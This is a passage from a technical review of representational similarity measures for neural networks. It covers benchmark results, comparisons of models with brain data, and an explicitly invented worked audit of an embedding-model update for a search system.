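The tests for random labels, shortcuts and augmentation use groups of five trained networks, on the assumption that networks in the same group are more similar than networks in different groups. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the measure rates every same-group pair as more similar than every mixed pair. Random similarity scores would give about 0.44 with two groups and 0.17 with five, so a value of 0.4 is no better than guessing with two groups but above chance with five. The other tests use rank correlations.

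The table shows the results for BERT on sentences from film reviews. Higher values are better. Jaccard similarity is the measure based on shared neighbours.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Jaccard | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.23 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Individual predictions | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.54 | −0.32 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
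| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

PWCCA ordered the layers perfectly in ReSi, although it failed Ding and colleagues' layer test. Unlike that test, ReSi compares layers within one network, so there is no noise from a second random initialisation.

No measure did best throughout. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best for images, and neighbour-based measures in general did well for graphs. Preprocessing also affected the scores. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first rescale both representations to the same size, but on BERT's random-label test the version with rescaling scored 0.49 and the version without it 0.86.

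ReSi covers only the last hidden layer, except in its layer test. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) used ReSi and Ding and colleagues' benchmark to test new measures that compare whole networks across several layers.

### What should a measure agree with?

A benchmark's result depends on which differences its designers consider important. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how well similarity measures separate 35 image models into families, such as convolutional networks and transformers. They scored each measure by subtracting the average similarity between families from the average similarity within them, then dividing by the typical standard deviation. RSA scored 3.95, soft matching 3.59, Procrustes 3.03 and linear prediction 2.02. Soft matching pairs up individual neurons, but can split one neuron among several partners. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that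 models from different families might have similar representations.

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, used behaviour as the standard instead. They trained linear classifiers on the representations of 19 image networks and compared the classifiers' predictions on 20 datasets. Behaviour clearly separated trained networks from untrained ones but barely separated convolutional networks from transformers. A measure that is very good at separating these two architecture families may therefore be detecting differences that have little effect on behaviour.

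Similarity in behaviour correlated best with Procrustes (0.70) and CKA (0.66), followed by RSA (0.53), linear prediction (0.30) and canonical correlation (0.22). But the gap between trained and untrained networks may account for much of these correlations, so the measures might rank differently when comparing two versions of one good model.

The popular similarity measures can all miss a change that matters. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained digit classifiers with an extra loss term that changed how the neurons were organised by function. RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores did not change significantly, but the networks' robustness to unfamiliar inputs did.

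Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, found a case where the right geometry is known in advance. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which can be measured from a recording without a neural network, give each vowel a position on a plane. They used RSA to compare this map of vowels with 27 representations of speech in 15 languages.

| Representation | Median RSA score |
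|---|---|
| The map itself | 1.00 |
| Pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Simple spectral features, without learning | 0.85 |
| Untrained networks | 0.50 |
| A model trained on images | 0.33 |

Simple features scored nearly as high as the speech model's 0.90, which without these controls would have seemed to be a result of training. The gap between them was only about 0.055, and choosing a different set of the same number of vowels changed it by 0.146 on average. RSA, CKA and Procrustes agreed on the gap's sign and rough size, so in this case the choice of inputs mattered more than the choice of measure.

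### Rankings against brain data

Neuroscientists use similarity measures to rank models by how closely they resemble a brain. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, compared recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, with recordings from monkeys doing the same task. The measures ranked the networks differently and differed on whether most networks beat baselines made from altered recordings.

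Cloos and colleagues also took random noise and adjusted it until its similarity to the recordings was nearly perfect. As the similarity rose, they noted the score at which a decoder could recover 90% of the task information. On one dataset, this score ranged from below 0.5 for one measure to almost 1 for another. For Procrustes, it was about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.8 on another. No single threshold for a good score therefore applies across measures and datasets.

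*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video models with brain scans of ten people watching short clips. The V-JEPA 2 family ranked first by both RSA and linear prediction. The best models matched or exceeded the similarity between two people's brains by linear prediction, but showed no sign of reaching that level by RSA.

A model counted as effectively equivalent to the leader if its average score lay within the leader's 95% interval, which was computed by resampling the ten people. In most brain regions, several models met this criterion. The criterion may overstate the number of ties, because a small lead that appears in all ten people would be convincing in a paired comparison.

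The choice of measure can also reverse conclusions about language models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared how 14 models arrange 75 behaviours. Across the 91 pairs of models, similarity rose with capability when measured by RSA (correlation 0.68) or neighbour overlap (0.40), but not by CKA (−0.38, which could be chance). This only partly matches the results of Gröger and colleagues, who found that the trend remained after calibration mainly in neighbour overlap. Here the trend was strongest in RSA, a global measure.

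### A worked audit of a search system

In this invented example, a company searches 200,000 help pages with an embedding model that represents each text by 768 coordinates. Its engineers have updated the model, and the company wants to know whether the geometry of the embeddings has changed in a way that matters.

The audit tests whether users will still find the right page after the company re-embeds every page with the new model. The system ranks pages by cosine similarity, so rotating all the vectors together or changing their lengths would not affect the results, and the measures should be insensitive to both. CKA is also unaffected by shifting all the vectors together, and canonical correlation is also unaffected by stretching, but either change can reorder the results. The operator therefore chooses RSA with cosine distances and the overlap of the ten nearest pages.

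If the company re-embedded only the queries and kept the old page vectors, even a rotation would ruin the search. The operator would then have to test new queries directly against the old pages.

For RSA, the operator samples 10,000 pages as inputs, about 13 times the number of coordinates. This ratio matters little for RSA but a lot for ordinary CKA, whose chance level could be as high as 0.61 with 500 pages but no higher than 0.07 with 10,000.

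Neighbour overlap needs the full set of pages, because the nearest pages in a sample are farther away than those that users see. The operator takes 2,000 real queries with known right answers, including 200 that contain a part number, and, for each query, uses each model to find the ten nearest pages among all 200,000.

To estimate a confidence interval, the operator resamples the queries many times and recomputes the average overlap each time. If the overlap has a standard deviation of 0.25 across 2,000 queries, its standard error is 0.25/√2,000, or 0.006, and the 95% interval extends about 0.01 either way. For RSA, the operator resamples pages and leaves out pairs that match a page with itself, since their zero distances would inflate the correlation.

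These intervals reflect only the choice of queries and pages. To measure the baseline variation between training runs, the operator retrains the old model five times with different random starts. Neither null calibration nor a fixed alarm threshold, such as the 5% in Raju's drift tests, can replace this step. Two unrelated models would share only 10/200,000 of their neighbours on average, so almost any two working models would pass a null-calibrated test.

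The operator tests the auditing tool with two controls, one harmless change and one harmful change. Ding and colleagues call such a test a counter-audit. For the harmless change, the operator applies the same rotation to all the old model's query and page vectors. For the harmful change, the operator swaps the vectors of 40% of the pages with those of other pages on the same broad topic, choosing partners too far apart to appear in the same top ten. This replaces 40% of the results, so the overlap falls to 0.60. It also removes the right page from 40% of the lists that contained it, which cuts the success rate from 90% to 54%.

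The table gives the invented results, all relative to the old model.

| Compared with the old model | RSA | Overlap of the top ten | Right page in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, unchanged | 1 | 1 | 90.0% |
| Rotated copy | 1 | 1 | 90.0% |
| Five retrained copies | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.74 | 89.4% to 90.5% |
| 40% of page vectors exchanged | 0.97 | 0.60 | 54.0% |
| Updated model | 0.94 | 0.58 | 90.8% |

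The rotation changed neither score, which is the correct result. RSA failed the harmful control because the damaged system scored higher than any retrained copy, so the update's RSA score of 0.94 provides little reassurance.

The overlap of 0.58, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.59, is well below that of the retrained copies, so the update seems to have changed the neighbours more than retraining does. But there are only six versions of the old model, so if the updated model were just another retraining, it would still have a one in seven chance of being the least similar of the seven. Lowering this chance to 5% would take 19 versions of the old model.

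Overlap also does not distinguish better results from worse ones. The updated model and the damaged system have almost the same overlap, but the updated model finds the right page 90.8% of the time and the damaged system 54%. Smaller faults could go unnoticed. Exchanging 30% of the vectors would cut the success rate to 63% but lower the overlap only to 0.70, the bottom of the range for retrained models.

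The operator therefore checks the retrieval results by type of query. For the 1,800 ordinary queries, the success rate rose from 90.2% to 93.0%. For the 200 with part numbers, it fell from 88% to 71%, while the retrained copies scored between 86% and 90%. The updated model lost 40 right answers in this group and gained 6. The change does matter, and the operator could delay the update or send queries with part numbers to a keyword search. If the operator had noticed this group only after seeing the results, they would need to confirm the finding on new queries.

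### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Needed baseline | What the result cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an update changed the overall arrangement? | RSA, with the distance that the application uses | Retrained copies of the old model | Whether the nearest neighbours are still the same |
| Will a search return the same results? | Neighbour overlap on the full collection | Retrained copies of the old model | Whether new results are better or worse |
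| Will an existing probe or monitor still work? | Its accuracy on the new representations | Its accuracy before the change | Whether a refitted probe would work |
| Do two different models share structure? | Neighbour overlap and calibrated CKA | Shuffled inputs and untrained networks | Whether the structure comes from the world or from shared data |
| Does a nuisance change leave the representation alone? | Invariance score | A change of similar size that should matter | How it responds to changes nobody tested |
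| Is the representation smooth? | Largest singular value and effective rank of the Jacobian, for realistic changes | The typical distance between representations | Whether there are steep places between the sampled inputs |
| Can one remove some of the coordinates? | Task accuracy on random subsets, with feature-split stability as a first check | Accuracy with all coordinates | Whether the full geometry is correct |
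| Does the model use the geometry? | Steering along it, or deleting it | Equally large changes in other directions | Whether the model uses it in other tasks |
| Does a model resemble a brain? | Several measures, reported together | Similarity between the brains of different people | Whether the two work by the same mechanism |
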